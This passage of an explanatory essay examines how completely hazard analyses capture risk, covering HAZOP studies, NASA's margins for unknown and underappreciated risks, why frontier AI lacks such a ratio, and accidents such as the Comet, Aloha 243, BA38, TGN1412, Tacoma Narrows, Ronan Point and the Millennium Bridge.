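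Mukharror and colleagues cite a 2017 dissertation by F. A. M. Alshethry at Texas A&M University for the claim that incomplete scenarios contributed to 52.5% of incidents. As they describe it, this figure includes incidents at plants where nobody had done a hazard analysis and cases where analysts had ignored earlier incidents, so it does not measure the share of accidents that a completed analysis missed.

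Suokas's 1985 work for the Technical Research Centre of Finland comes closer to that. He counted the hazards that appeared in accident reports and checked how many of them a HAZOP had also found. According to Caseley and colleagues, the HAZOP had found 71% and missed 29%. They could find no later published use of his measures in industry. They also note that a system may go out of service before accidents have revealed all its hazards.

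The share of accidents that analysts failed to foresee should overstate the share of hazards they miss, even when the accident figure is accurate. Companies build safeguards against the hazards on their lists, so unlisted hazards should cause more than their share of accidents. Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards, the analysts list 90 of them, and safeguards make accidents from the listed ones ten times less likely. The ten unlisted hazards would then cause slightly more than half of all accidents, although the list was 90% complete.

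For the public, though, the share of accidents matters more than the share of hazards. Even with a list that is 90% complete, most of the remaining danger at this plant comes from the missing 10%.

Some recent evidence suggests that scenarios that analysts missed are not the main cause of ordinary industrial accidents. Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, classified 81 chemical releases in the United States between 2020 and 2025. The most common primary factor was the condition of the equipment (22 incidents), followed by human and organisational factors (19) and operating procedures (11). Poor hazard analysis appeared only as a secondary factor. But they worked from short summaries by the US Chemical Safety Board of incidents it had not fully investigated. A summary that attributes a leak to a corroded pipe may not show whether the plant's analysts had listed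 corrosion of that pipe as a hazard.

Hazard analysts have missed some very large accidents. In 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse and killed about 30 people. In 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the cloud of vapour exploded. Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters*, found that the hazard identification done for the sites' safety reports, which European law on major accident hazards required, had not captured either scenario.

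Analysts could have imagined the Toulouse explosion, because a fertiliser containing ammonium nitrate had exploded at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and killed more than 500 people. Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2013) give three reasons why analysts miss such scenarios in *Towards a new approach for the identification of atypical accident scenarios*: they underrate the risk, they don't know about related events and early warnings, and their techniques don't lead them to the scenario. Only the last is a failure of the search method. Analysts can also think of an unusual scenario but leave it out as not credible without recording a proper assessment.

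Two disasters cannot show how often safety reports miss a hazard. People study Toulouse and Buncefield partly because the safety reports missed them, and few people write papers about sites where the report listed the right scenario and the safeguards worked.

### When repeated studies find less

Chemical plants repeat their HAZOPs every few years. In *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, Kenny (2019) reports that at the oil company ExxonMobil, the number of medium and higher risks that teams discovered fell substantially with each new HAZOP of the same unit. Kenny's explanation is that earlier teams had already found the larger risks and the company had dealt with them.

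A HAZOP team probably finds fewer new hazards over time partly because fewer remain. But the same would happen if the team had found all the hazards that HAZOP can find, while others remained. Boredom could also have this effect. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that a HAZOP leads a team to the same scenario several times. The repetition gives the team a second chance to notice the scenario, but it is also tedious and makes people less interested in suggesting causes.

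A falling count of newly discovered hazards cannot show on its own that a list is nearly complete. Analysts also need to try a different kind of search. Finding very few new hazards that way would justify more confidence in the list, while finding many would show that the count fell because the first method had already found most of the hazards it could.

ExxonMobil now alternates full HAZOPs with "delta HAZOPs", in which the team reviews only what has changed since the last study and looks closely at operating data. In 2018, a team at Fawley examined a unit where towers could overfill with liquid, as one did before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. An earlier assessment had rated the risk as low. Operating data showed that the high-level alarm on the worst tower had gone off 14 times since that assessment, a sharp increase on previous years. Interruptions to the steam supply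 were shutting the unit down two or three times a year, and the level could rise too far during the restarts. The alarm was also set within the normal operating range, so operators could get used to ignoring it. The team concluded that the dangerous situation occurred about ten times as often as previously assumed, and raised the risk to medium for this tower and seven similar ones.

These eight findings do not show whether hazard identification was complete, because the previous HAZOP had already listed the hazard. The risks had been underappreciated, and the plant's operation had changed since that assessment. A delta HAZOP is a good way to find old estimates that are wrong, but Kenny acknowledges that it misses whatever the previous team missed.

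The Danish study by Taylor and colleagues is a better test, although it covers only one small plant. They analysed a new unit for distilling methanol, which is poisonous and highly flammable, while engineers were still designing it. Their version of HAZOP was meant to cover all disturbances in the plant, and it led to 12 changes in the design. They then went through the operating procedure step by step and asked what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object and so on. This led to another 23 changes. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes on a checklist based on some 2,000 accident reports and found one more hazard.

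If the analysts had repeated the HAZOP instead of using a second method, they might have found little and concluded that the list was almost complete. The second method found more partly because its questions were different, and partly because the operating procedures did not yet exist when the team did the HAZOP. In a batch plant, the normal state changes from one step to the next, and the team could not search for deviations from a state that nobody had yet described.

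Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, makes this criticism more broadly. She argues that HAZOP and other standard tools rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because plants now depend on computers and people do different jobs in them. Leveson developed STPA as an alternative, so she is not neutral, but the Danish results fit her argument fairly well.

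In the last days of testing, the Danish team was surprised to find a serious hazard. A single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the still at any time, and might release boiling methanol. The team had identified this problem before in general terms, but the note about what to do was ambiguous, a few safety changes had reduced the problem without solving it, and nobody had analysed the design again after those changes.

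## How large have unlisted risks been in new technologies?

Engineers can get a better idea of how much danger missed hazards add up to by comparing the calculated probability of disaster with the actual rate than by counting the hazards. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett made this comparison for the Space Shuttle, other launch vehicles and nuclear reactors in their NASA-funded paper, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They propose adding a margin to the calculated probability for any new system to cover such risks.

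The calculated figures come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list accident scenarios, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates into a total. The total therefore excludes any scenario they did not list. Project managers routinely hold reserves for cost, schedule and weight, but space and nuclear safety policies did not require a reserve for the probability of disaster. Benjamin and colleagues argue that omitting this reserve amounts to assuming the missing risks are small.

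### From a calculated risk to a corrected one

The size of the margin depends on a ratio, here called K:

K = total risk when the system enters service / known risk

The known risk is the risk a thorough PRA would have calculated at the time. If K is 1, the analysis missed no significant risk. If K is 5, the unknown and underappreciated risks together are four times as large as the known risk. Benjamin and colleagues call this multiple, K − 1, the margin ratio.

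Suppose analysts calculate that a new spacecraft has a 1 in 300 chance of killing its crew on each flight, and the space agency will accept at most 1 in 150. The calculated risk is half the limit, but if K is 5, the corrected risk is 5 in 300, or 1 in 60, and the spacecraft fails. To pass, the developer would have to bring the calculated risk down to 1 in 750.

*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains how this would work in a safety case. The developer argues that the calculated risk is below the stricter limit (1 in 750 in the example). The organisation overseeing the developer argues that the gap between the two limits is wide enough to cover whatever the analysis missed. Neither has to claim that the list of hazards is complete, but the overseeing organisation has to defend an estimate of how much risk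 the missing hazards add.

### The Shuttle, launcher and reactor figures

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) from the end of the Shuttle programme, which included everything NASA had learned in 30 years, to estimate the risk on earlier flights. For the first flight, the chance of losing the crew came to about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risks as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had never happened, using the end-of-programme values for booster failure and debris strikes, the causes of those accidents. Before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have predicted, and before the 87th it was about three times.

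They also collected the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. They estimated K separately for three of the older rocket families. It was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya, which engineers developed in a great hurry early in the Cold War, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for Delta, an improved version of the Thor rocket. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, so engineers had already found many of the problems.

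The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), put the chance of a core melt at a nuclear reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate.

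The reactor ratios are uncertain. At the predicted rate, 15,080 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average, with about a 4% chance of three or more. The higher ratio also depends on stopping the count soon after Chernobyl. The prediction was for American reactors, which had only one of the three accidents.

### The recommended margins

Benjamin and colleagues turned these results into guidelines for systems not yet in service. In the table below, "new technology" includes new combinations of existing technology, designs scaled up beyond what engineers understand, and systems whose parts are so closely linked that problems spread quickly.

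| Margin ratio (K − 1) | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 cycles of operation of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety; or significant time pressure and new technology, but with safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle, if it had had the post-Columbia improvements from the start |
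| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The Shuttle as NASA flew it |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, and technology well beyond what engineers understand | Soyuz and Molniya |

Hierarchical management also raises the margin, because people lower down may find it harder to pass on bad news. The case for time pressure rests partly on research on human error, where one widely used method assumes that a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely.

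The order of the rows is plausible, but the numbers come mostly from four launch systems. Soyuz had both extreme time pressure and new technology, and Delta had neither, so the data cannot show how much each condition contributes. Benjamin and colleagues present the table as a guide to typical sizes and recommend using other estimates where better data exist.

More recent launch data support the idea that experience helps. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked at the first two flights of each new American launch vehicle since 1980, counting only developers with at least five earlier successful launches. Of 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 10%. Many of these vehicles were new versions of existing rockets, so the lower rate is roughly what one would expect from the table.

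### Does risk halve every 40 flights?

Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to the early flights of Soyuz and Molniya, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle, and found that the total risk halved in about 40 flights for each. They attribute this to engineers removing each unknown or underappreciated risk as soon as a failure revealed its cause.

The Shuttle does not fit this curve well. A risk that halves every 40 flights should fall by about a third in 25, but Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights. The risk fell in steps, mainly after NASA learned from the two accidents what was wrong. It also rose once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. So flying makes a system safer only when somebody discovers a problem and fixes it without creating another.

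Engineers can discover a problem before it causes an accident. Before each disaster, Shuttles had returned from earlier flights with signs of the problem that later caused it. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, recommend that engineers define a system's normal range of behaviour in advance and investigate every departure from it, including those that don't look like near misses.

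### Unlisted risks and underrated ones

The Shuttle's ratio of 5 is weak evidence about hazards missing from a list. NASA knew before the Challenger accident that the O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and knew before the Columbia accident that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the low estimates largely to overconfidence after earlier successes and to poor validation, such as the failure to check a model of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. They think testing had exposed most of the Shuttle's unknown risks before its first flight.

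The first two reactor accidents are closer to real omissions. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, and the Reactor Safety Study had not considered that problem when it estimated how likely the emergency cooling was to fail. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover.

The 28% early failure rate shows that new rockets are dangerous, but it doesn't measure how many hazards were unlisted, because early failures came from both listed and unlisted hazards. Guarro (2014), in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*, sorted the failures of American launch vehicles from 1957 to early 2011 by root cause. Most came from errors in design, workmanship or process, and no known failure came from a part breaking at random. A badly assembled engine is hardly an unlisted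 hazard, since every rocket engineer knows that engines can fail.

This mixing does not matter much when deciding whether to fly, because the risk to the crew is the same either way. It does matter when claiming that the list of hazards is complete, because K could be 5 even with a complete list if the estimates were bad. A longer search for hazards would not have fixed the Shuttle's estimates.

### What is the ratio multiplying?

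The reliability of a correction factor depends on the prediction it corrects. The Shuttle's K uses a prediction that Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed afterwards, and the predictions made at the time varied widely. In 1982 the consultants J. H. Wiggins Co. used engineering judgement to put the risk of losing the crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another consultant relied more on data and estimated about 1 in 35. Dividing Hamlin's 1 in 12 for the first flight by these predictions gives values of K from about 3 to more than 800.

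A narrow analysis inflates the ratio in Guarro's main example. The published design estimate for the Titan IV rocket implied that its core and boosters would fail about once in 400 launches. They failed in 2 of 39, about 20 times as often. With the Centaur upper stage, the rocket failed nearly ten times as often as estimated. But design estimates of this kind deliberately omit design and workmanship errors and cover little besides random failures of parts. Benjamin and colleagues say their margins apply only when the known risk comes from a full-scope PRA. They cite Guarro's paper in support of their highest margin, even though the Titan IV estimates do not meet that condition.

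Even a full analysis may not give a stable estimate of risk. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) reviewed the evidence on quantitative risk assessment and concluded that claims of its real-world accuracy are false. They rely mainly on exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant from the same data. The teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill civilians often differed by a factor of a thousand, and in some cases by a factor of a million. Multiplying estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million by 5 still leaves them a factor of a thousand apart.

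Rae and colleagues still think the analysis probably helps people design safer systems when it is done well. They also list mistakes that make a calculated risk too low, such as ignoring software, operators, organisational failures or maintenance, or assuming that a system is safe whenever it behaves as designed. Teams in the gas-release exercises could choose their own methods, so analysts who follow one detailed standard might agree more closely. But a margin of 4 is too small to cover disagreements as large as those between these teams.

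Using a ratio can also understate the total risk when safeguards address only the listed risks. Benjamin and colleagues justify the ratio by arguing that measures against known risks often reduce unknown ones too. For example, after the Columbia accident, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle's surface in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the argument fails for narrow fixes. In the earlier example, the unlisted and underrated risks came to 4 in 300. Suppose the developer reduces the calculated risk from 1 in 300 to 1 in 750 with safeguards that each stop exactly one listed scenario. The formula now gives a total of 1 in 150, which just meets the limit. But the other risks have not changed, so the true total is about 1 in 68, more than twice the limit.

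### Later use and alternatives

NASA has kept the idea in its *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024), which has an appendix on estimating margins for unknown and underappreciated risks. Benjamin and Everett, who developed the method, also helped write the handbook, so the appendix shows that they still use the method but doesn't independently test it.

Dezfuli has also become more cautious about one assumption behind it, that a calculated risk is correct for a mature system once experience has removed the surprises. Youngblood and Dezfuli call this "a hope, rather than an insight". Some unlisted risks may be built into the design, and each modification can add new ways to fail. They treat the calculated figure as the lowest risk the mature system could achieve.

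Cross and Vesely estimate the risk of a rocket's first flight from flight history instead of multiplying a PRA result. They use how often each major element, such as an upper-stage engine or a stage separation, failed on the first two flights of earlier rockets. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket, this gives a 13% chance of failure, which drops to 9% if some of the elements have already flown successfully on other vehicles. The estimate includes causes that no analyst had listed only if they made earlier rockets fail, and Cross and Vesely warn that new technologies may fail in ways that have never happened before.

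### Why frontier AI has no such ratio

Frontier AI meets most of the conditions that raise the margin. The technology is new and complex, developers scale it up beyond what they understand, and competition puts them under time pressure. How they rank safety against schedule is less clear, since OpenAI, for example, has slowed a release for safety reasons. If the table applied to AI, the margin ratio would probably be 4 or more.

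But nobody has a sound figure for the known risk. Anthropic's February 2026 report judges the risk from each of four threat models to be low but gives no probabilities, so there is no number to multiply by 5. Even if Anthropic gave probabilities for the four, their sum would be a limited-scope estimate, which Benjamin and colleagues exclude.

The total risk is just as hard to measure. Rocket engineers had hundreds of failures to count, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a short period without one is weak evidence that the risk is small. It is also unclear what to count as the equivalent of a flight. An Atlas launch was one attempt with a rocket much like the previous one, whereas a model handles a vast number of different tasks and its developer may replace it within months. The replacement may have abilities that the old model lacked, so unexpected failures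 may keep appearing.

Developers could measure a ratio for smaller failures that happen often enough to count. For example, before each release a developer could record how many times it expects users to get past a particular filter in the first six months, then compare this with the number it finds. The result might not carry over to catastrophes, which may have different causes. But a developer that adds no margin is in effect using a K of 1, which Benjamin and colleagues reserve for systems with a long operating record and a risk that has stopped falling.

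## Which failures did aviation, medicine and structural engineering not foresee?

A ratio like K roughly estimates how much danger analysts missed, but it doesn't show what kinds of hazards they missed or why. Accident reports are more useful for that because investigators reconstruct what the designers had checked. Most of the systems below had passed every test that the rules required at the time.

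### Two fuselages that passed their tests

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner. It flew so high that its cabin had to hold much more pressure than earlier cabins, and the metal stretched a little on every flight. De Havilland designed the cabin to withstand 2.5 times its working pressure and tested it at double the working pressure. The design figure was higher than any country required, according to the *Report on the Accident to Comet G-ALYP* from Lord Cohen's court of inquiry.

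The company assumed that a cabin that survived one large overload would also survive thousands of ordinary flights. It pressurised one section of cabin repeatedly, and that section lasted about 18,000 cycles. But the same section had already been through the overload test, which had stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points and unintentionally made it more resistant to fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

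On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, describes how the fleet stopped flying while engineers modified the areas they suspected, without knowing the cause. According to This Day in Aviation, more than 60 modifications were recommended. Flights resumed in late March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples.

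The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a whole Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the cabin failed. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* reports that it failed at the corner of a hatch window after 3,060 cycles, including its earlier flights. The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 flights, so even if de Havilland had run this test before 1952, it would have overstated that aircraft's life by a factor of more than two. The court blamed fatigue for the Elba crash. Nobody could recover the Naples wreckage, and the court concluded only that the same cause was "at least possible" there, according to the minister's statement in Hansard (1955).

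Fatigue was a known hazard. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the Crown's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing *No Highway*, a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that an airliner will crash because of metal fatigue. De Havilland misjudged how quickly a pressure cabin would fatigue and whether a static test could rule fatigue out. Cohen did not blame the company for this, given what engineers then knew. Walker (1956), in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue*, wrote that the tank tests had shown cabins to be more vulnerable than people had generally supposed. Testing whole cabins for fatigue became normal practice.

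Downer describes how Boeing tested the 737 for fatigue. Its engineers pressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks. They expected the worst hole in the skin to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. Straps inside the skin stopped the tear before it reached the design limit of 40 inches.

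On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost 18 feet of fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It was 19 years old and had flown short routes in warm, salty air. The glue between its skin panels had partly failed, letting in salt water that corroded the joints. Tiny cracks grew from neighbouring rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one too long for the fuselage's straps to stop. The fuselage Boeing had originally tested was new, dry and well glued. Boeing later tested an old one, but its glue was sound and it had not flown in Hawaii.

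Downer's view that this was an epistemic accident, which nobody could have foreseen, is only partly convincing. In its 1989 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Aloha for its maintenance and the FAA for not requiring inspections of all the joints that Boeing had proposed to inspect. So Boeing knew that these joints could corrode and crack, but engineers had not understood how fast many small cracks could become one large one. After the accident, American regulators and manufacturers introduced inspection programmes for ageing aircraft.

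### Ice at the wrong temperature

Jet fuel always contains a little water, which can freeze. Engineers had studied the problem since the 1950s, and regulators required aircraft to cope with a reasonable amount of water in the fuel. But the rules were based on the assumption that the effects would be worst when the fuel was coldest, as FAA's *Boeing 777-236ER* explains.

British Airways Flight 38 left Beijing for London on 17 January 2008. The crew expected extreme cold on the route and monitored the fuel temperature, which fell to −34°C. That was well above the fuel's freezing point, which tests later measured at −57°C. On the final approach to Heathrow, 720 feet above the ground, the right engine lost power, and seven seconds later so did the left. The Boeing 777 came down 330 metres short of the runway. All 152 people on board survived.

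The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded in its *Report on the Accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (2010) that ice had probably built up in the fuel pipes during hours of cruising, when the engines were using little fuel. Ice crystals in fuel are soft and stick to the inside of pipes between about −5°C and −20°C, but do not seem to stick at −35°C and below. When the engines needed more fuel on the approach, the faster flow probably washed the ice loose all at once, and it collected on the front of the heat exchanger, which uses hot engine oil to warm the fuel and keep ice out of the parts behind it.

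The heat exchanger met the certification requirements. In the laboratory, investigators could block it only by using roughly 100 times the water concentration the requirements specified. The flight's fuel contained a normal amount of water, about five litres in 79 tonnes, but ice could reach the necessary concentration because it had built up for hours and then come loose within seconds. A test with a steady trickle of water would not have revealed this, however cold the fuel.

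Earlier flights had not revealed the hazard either. The investigators searched the records of 175,000 flights and found no other with the same combination of low fuel flow in cruise, high flow on approach, and cold fuel. There had been a partial warning in 1958, when a B-52 bomber crashed in South Dakota after ice blocked its fuel pump screens, but that aircraft had too much water in its tanks. Research in the 1950s had covered how ice forms in fuel systems but not what happens when accumulated ice breaks free, and the AAIB concluded that "the risk was unrecognised at that time".

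The FAA first required new procedures for clearing ice in flight. In November 2008, when an engine on a Delta 777 lost power at 39,000 feet, the crew reduced the engine to idle, the ice melted, and power returned. Rolls-Royce then redesigned the heat exchanger. On the old version, the fuel tubes stuck out about 4 millimetres from the front, and ice gathered around them. The new version has flush tubes, and the problem has not recurred on 777s with Rolls-Royce engines.

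### A safeguard that an update seems to have lost

Particles from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1. Aviation regulators have long required protection against this, according to Daniels (2025) in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list. Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear software, which kept three copies of all critical data so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the other two.

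On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The dive lasted four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA. The autopilot corrected the dive and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries (NTSB record, reproduced by NTSB Reports, 2025).

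Airbus traced the problem to software version L104 in the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. On 28 November, it sent airlines an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), telling them to go back to the previous version before the next flight. It warned that in the worst case the elevators could move enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The fix took about three hours of labour per aircraft. According to *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by the Belgian space weather centre STCE, the recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, and fewer than 100 were still on the ground by 1 December.

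Earlier versions of the software did not have this weakness, and AeroMorning reports that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Daniels guesses that the developers added a function without protecting the new data it relied on. Ladkin (2025), in the same discussion, considered two explanations but was still puzzled: the newer computers' hardware may be more sensitive to radiation, or the new software may take an action in some state that radiation can easily imitate.

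The radiation explanation is an inference. Airbus ruled out the other scenarios it tried on a test simulator and blamed "intense solar radiation" in its press release. The Belgian analysts found no burst of solar particles that day and think a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was more likely. The NTSB record lists the software design only as a possible contributing factor. In *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency kept its ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install suitable versions besides the old one.

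Airbus also already knew that an unexpected dive was a hazard. In 2008, an A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 passengers. A faulty sensor unit had sent spikes of false data, and a limitation in the flight-control software let two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart trigger a dive. Engineers had therefore identified both the hazard and bit flips as a cause before L104. If Daniels is right, the failure was in checking that a new version still had the old protection.

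In the case of the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing had considered the failure itself. A system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing's assessment covered MCAS acting when it should not, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor fault, which also set off several other alarms and confused the crews. Boeing had underappreciated the risk from a hazard it had already identified, so a longer list of hazards would not have helped.

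### A dose judged safe from monkeys

TGN1412 was an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells by binding to their CD28 receptor. The German company TeGenero developed it hoping to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. TeGenero had given it to macaques at doses of up to 50 milligrams per kilogram without serious harm. For the first human trial, the company chose 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose.

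On 13 March 2006, staff at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London gave the drug TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated the men, described the result later that year in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*. Within 90 minutes the men had headaches, nausea and fever, and within a day all six were critically ill with failing organs. They all survived.

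The British medicines regulator found no contamination and no mistake in the dose. TeGenero had also reasonably asked whether the antibody would bind to the monkeys' CD28 as it does to the human version, and it does. However, Eastwood and colleagues reported in 2010 that the kind of T cell that did the damage carries CD28 in humans but not in macaques. When the drug activates these cells in humans, they release large amounts of inflammatory signals.

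TeGenero's laboratory tests on human cells had also missed the reaction. Stebbings and colleagues showed in 2007 that human blood cells hardly respond when the antibody floats freely in the sample, but respond strongly when it is fixed to a surface. Before the trial, nobody had a particular reason to test it fixed to a surface.

An expert group under Gordon Duff, which the British government set up after the trial, found a mistake that did not depend on any of this. The dose was small compared with what the monkeys had tolerated, but it was enough to bind to most of a volunteer's CD28 receptors. For a drug designed to activate the immune system, the group recommended starting from the lowest dose expected to have any effect. It also recommended treating one volunteer first and waiting. With that precaution, one man would probably have fallen ill instead of six. When researchers later tried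 the same antibody, they started with a thousandth of the London dose and the volunteers had no such reaction.

### Harms that appear after approval

TGN1412 failed on its first day in humans, but most harms from medicines appear more slowly. The best evidence about these slower harms comes from a study of all the new drugs approved in a decade, rather than only those that led to disasters. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs for a median of 11.7 years. It tracked withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American label), and safety communications from the FDA.

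The drugs had 123 safety events after approval: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. These events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. For those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

Trials miss many of these harms because they are too small and too short. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. In a trial where 1,000 people take it, the chance of seeing a case is under 10%. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure, but doctors may need years to connect the cases to the drug. Trials also tend to exclude people who are old, pregnant or taking many other medicines, and doctors later prescribe the drug to some of them.

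Events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved under its accelerated procedure or close to its deadline for a decision. This fits the pattern for rockets, where time pressure was associated with larger margins for missed risks, but drugs on the accelerated route also differ from others in ways that could explain the higher rate. Psychiatric drugs and biological drugs, such as antibodies, also had more events.

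The 32% figure doesn't measure the share of drugs with an unforeseen harm, because some warnings concerned risks that reviewers had known about at approval but judged less serious. The true share could still be higher than 32%, because regulators act only on harms that somebody has noticed.

### Bridges, wind, gas and footsteps

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, but the girders that stiffened the deck were only 8 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, one of the leading bridge engineers of the time, used a theory of how the weight of a long span helps it resist loads. His calculations treated the wind as a steady sideways push, and by that standard the bridge was strong enough.

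The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, much weaker than the steady wind it could have withstood. The deck had moved up and down in the wind since the bridge opened, and that morning it also began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow around the deck, and because of the deck's shape, the changed airflow twisted it further. Ammann, von Kármán and Woodruff investigated the collapse for the US government and reported in 1941 that the design had followed accepted practice, which did not account for such dynamic effects.

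The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 from an effect that aircraft designers already knew as flutter and tested wings for. Bridge builders had also met something like it in the nineteenth century, when wind wrecked several suspension bridges, including the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836. Later engineers made decks heavy and stiff, which prevented the problem. Their successors forgot why decks had been stiff and gradually made them lighter again. Since the collapse, engineers have tested models of long bridges in wind tunnels. The replacement bridge at Tacoma has deep, open trusses that let the wind through.

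Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London, was two months old when a gas explosion on the 18th floor blew out a load-bearing wall on 16 May 1968. The floors above fell, and their weight brought down the whole corner of the building. Four people died. The builders had used a system of factory-made concrete panels that Danish engineers had developed for much lower buildings.

The public inquiry, by Griffiths, Pugsley and Saunders (1968), found that the design complied with the building regulations. The designers had checked that the walls could carry the floors and withstand the wind. They had not considered what would happen to the rest of the building if one wall were lost, and the regulations did not require them to.

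They could have estimated the risk of an explosion. The inquiry used figures that put explosions serious enough to damage a building's structure at about 3.5 per million homes per year. For a block of 110 flats over 60 years, the risk is 3.5 × 110 × 60 per million, or about 2.3%, which is about one such block in 43. Building rules introduced afterwards require a structure to survive the loss of a part.

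London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Its engineers at Arup had checked that footsteps would not make it bounce too much, as the British standard required. The standard did not cover sideways movement in the same way. On the first day, with up to about 2,000 people on it at a time, the bridge swayed from side to side by as much as 7 centimetres. It closed two days later.

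People push slightly sideways with each step. When a bridge sways, they adjust their walking to keep their balance, and this can push the bridge further in the direction it is already moving. Arup's engineers, Dallard and colleagues, measured the effect by having growing numbers of people walk across the closed bridge. In *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001), they reported that the sideways force was proportional to the bridge's sideways speed. In effect, each walker cancels a little of the bridge's damping, its natural tendency to stop moving. This gives a critical number of walkers:

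N = 8πζfM / k

Here ζ is the bridge's damping ratio, f is the frequency of the sway, M is the moving mass of the bridge in that motion, and k is a constant for how strongly people respond, about 300 newton-seconds per metre in the tests. The sway dies away with fewer than N walkers and keeps growing with more. On the north span, the sway stayed small until there were about 160 walkers and then grew quickly, so the bridge would have looked safe in a test with 100 people.

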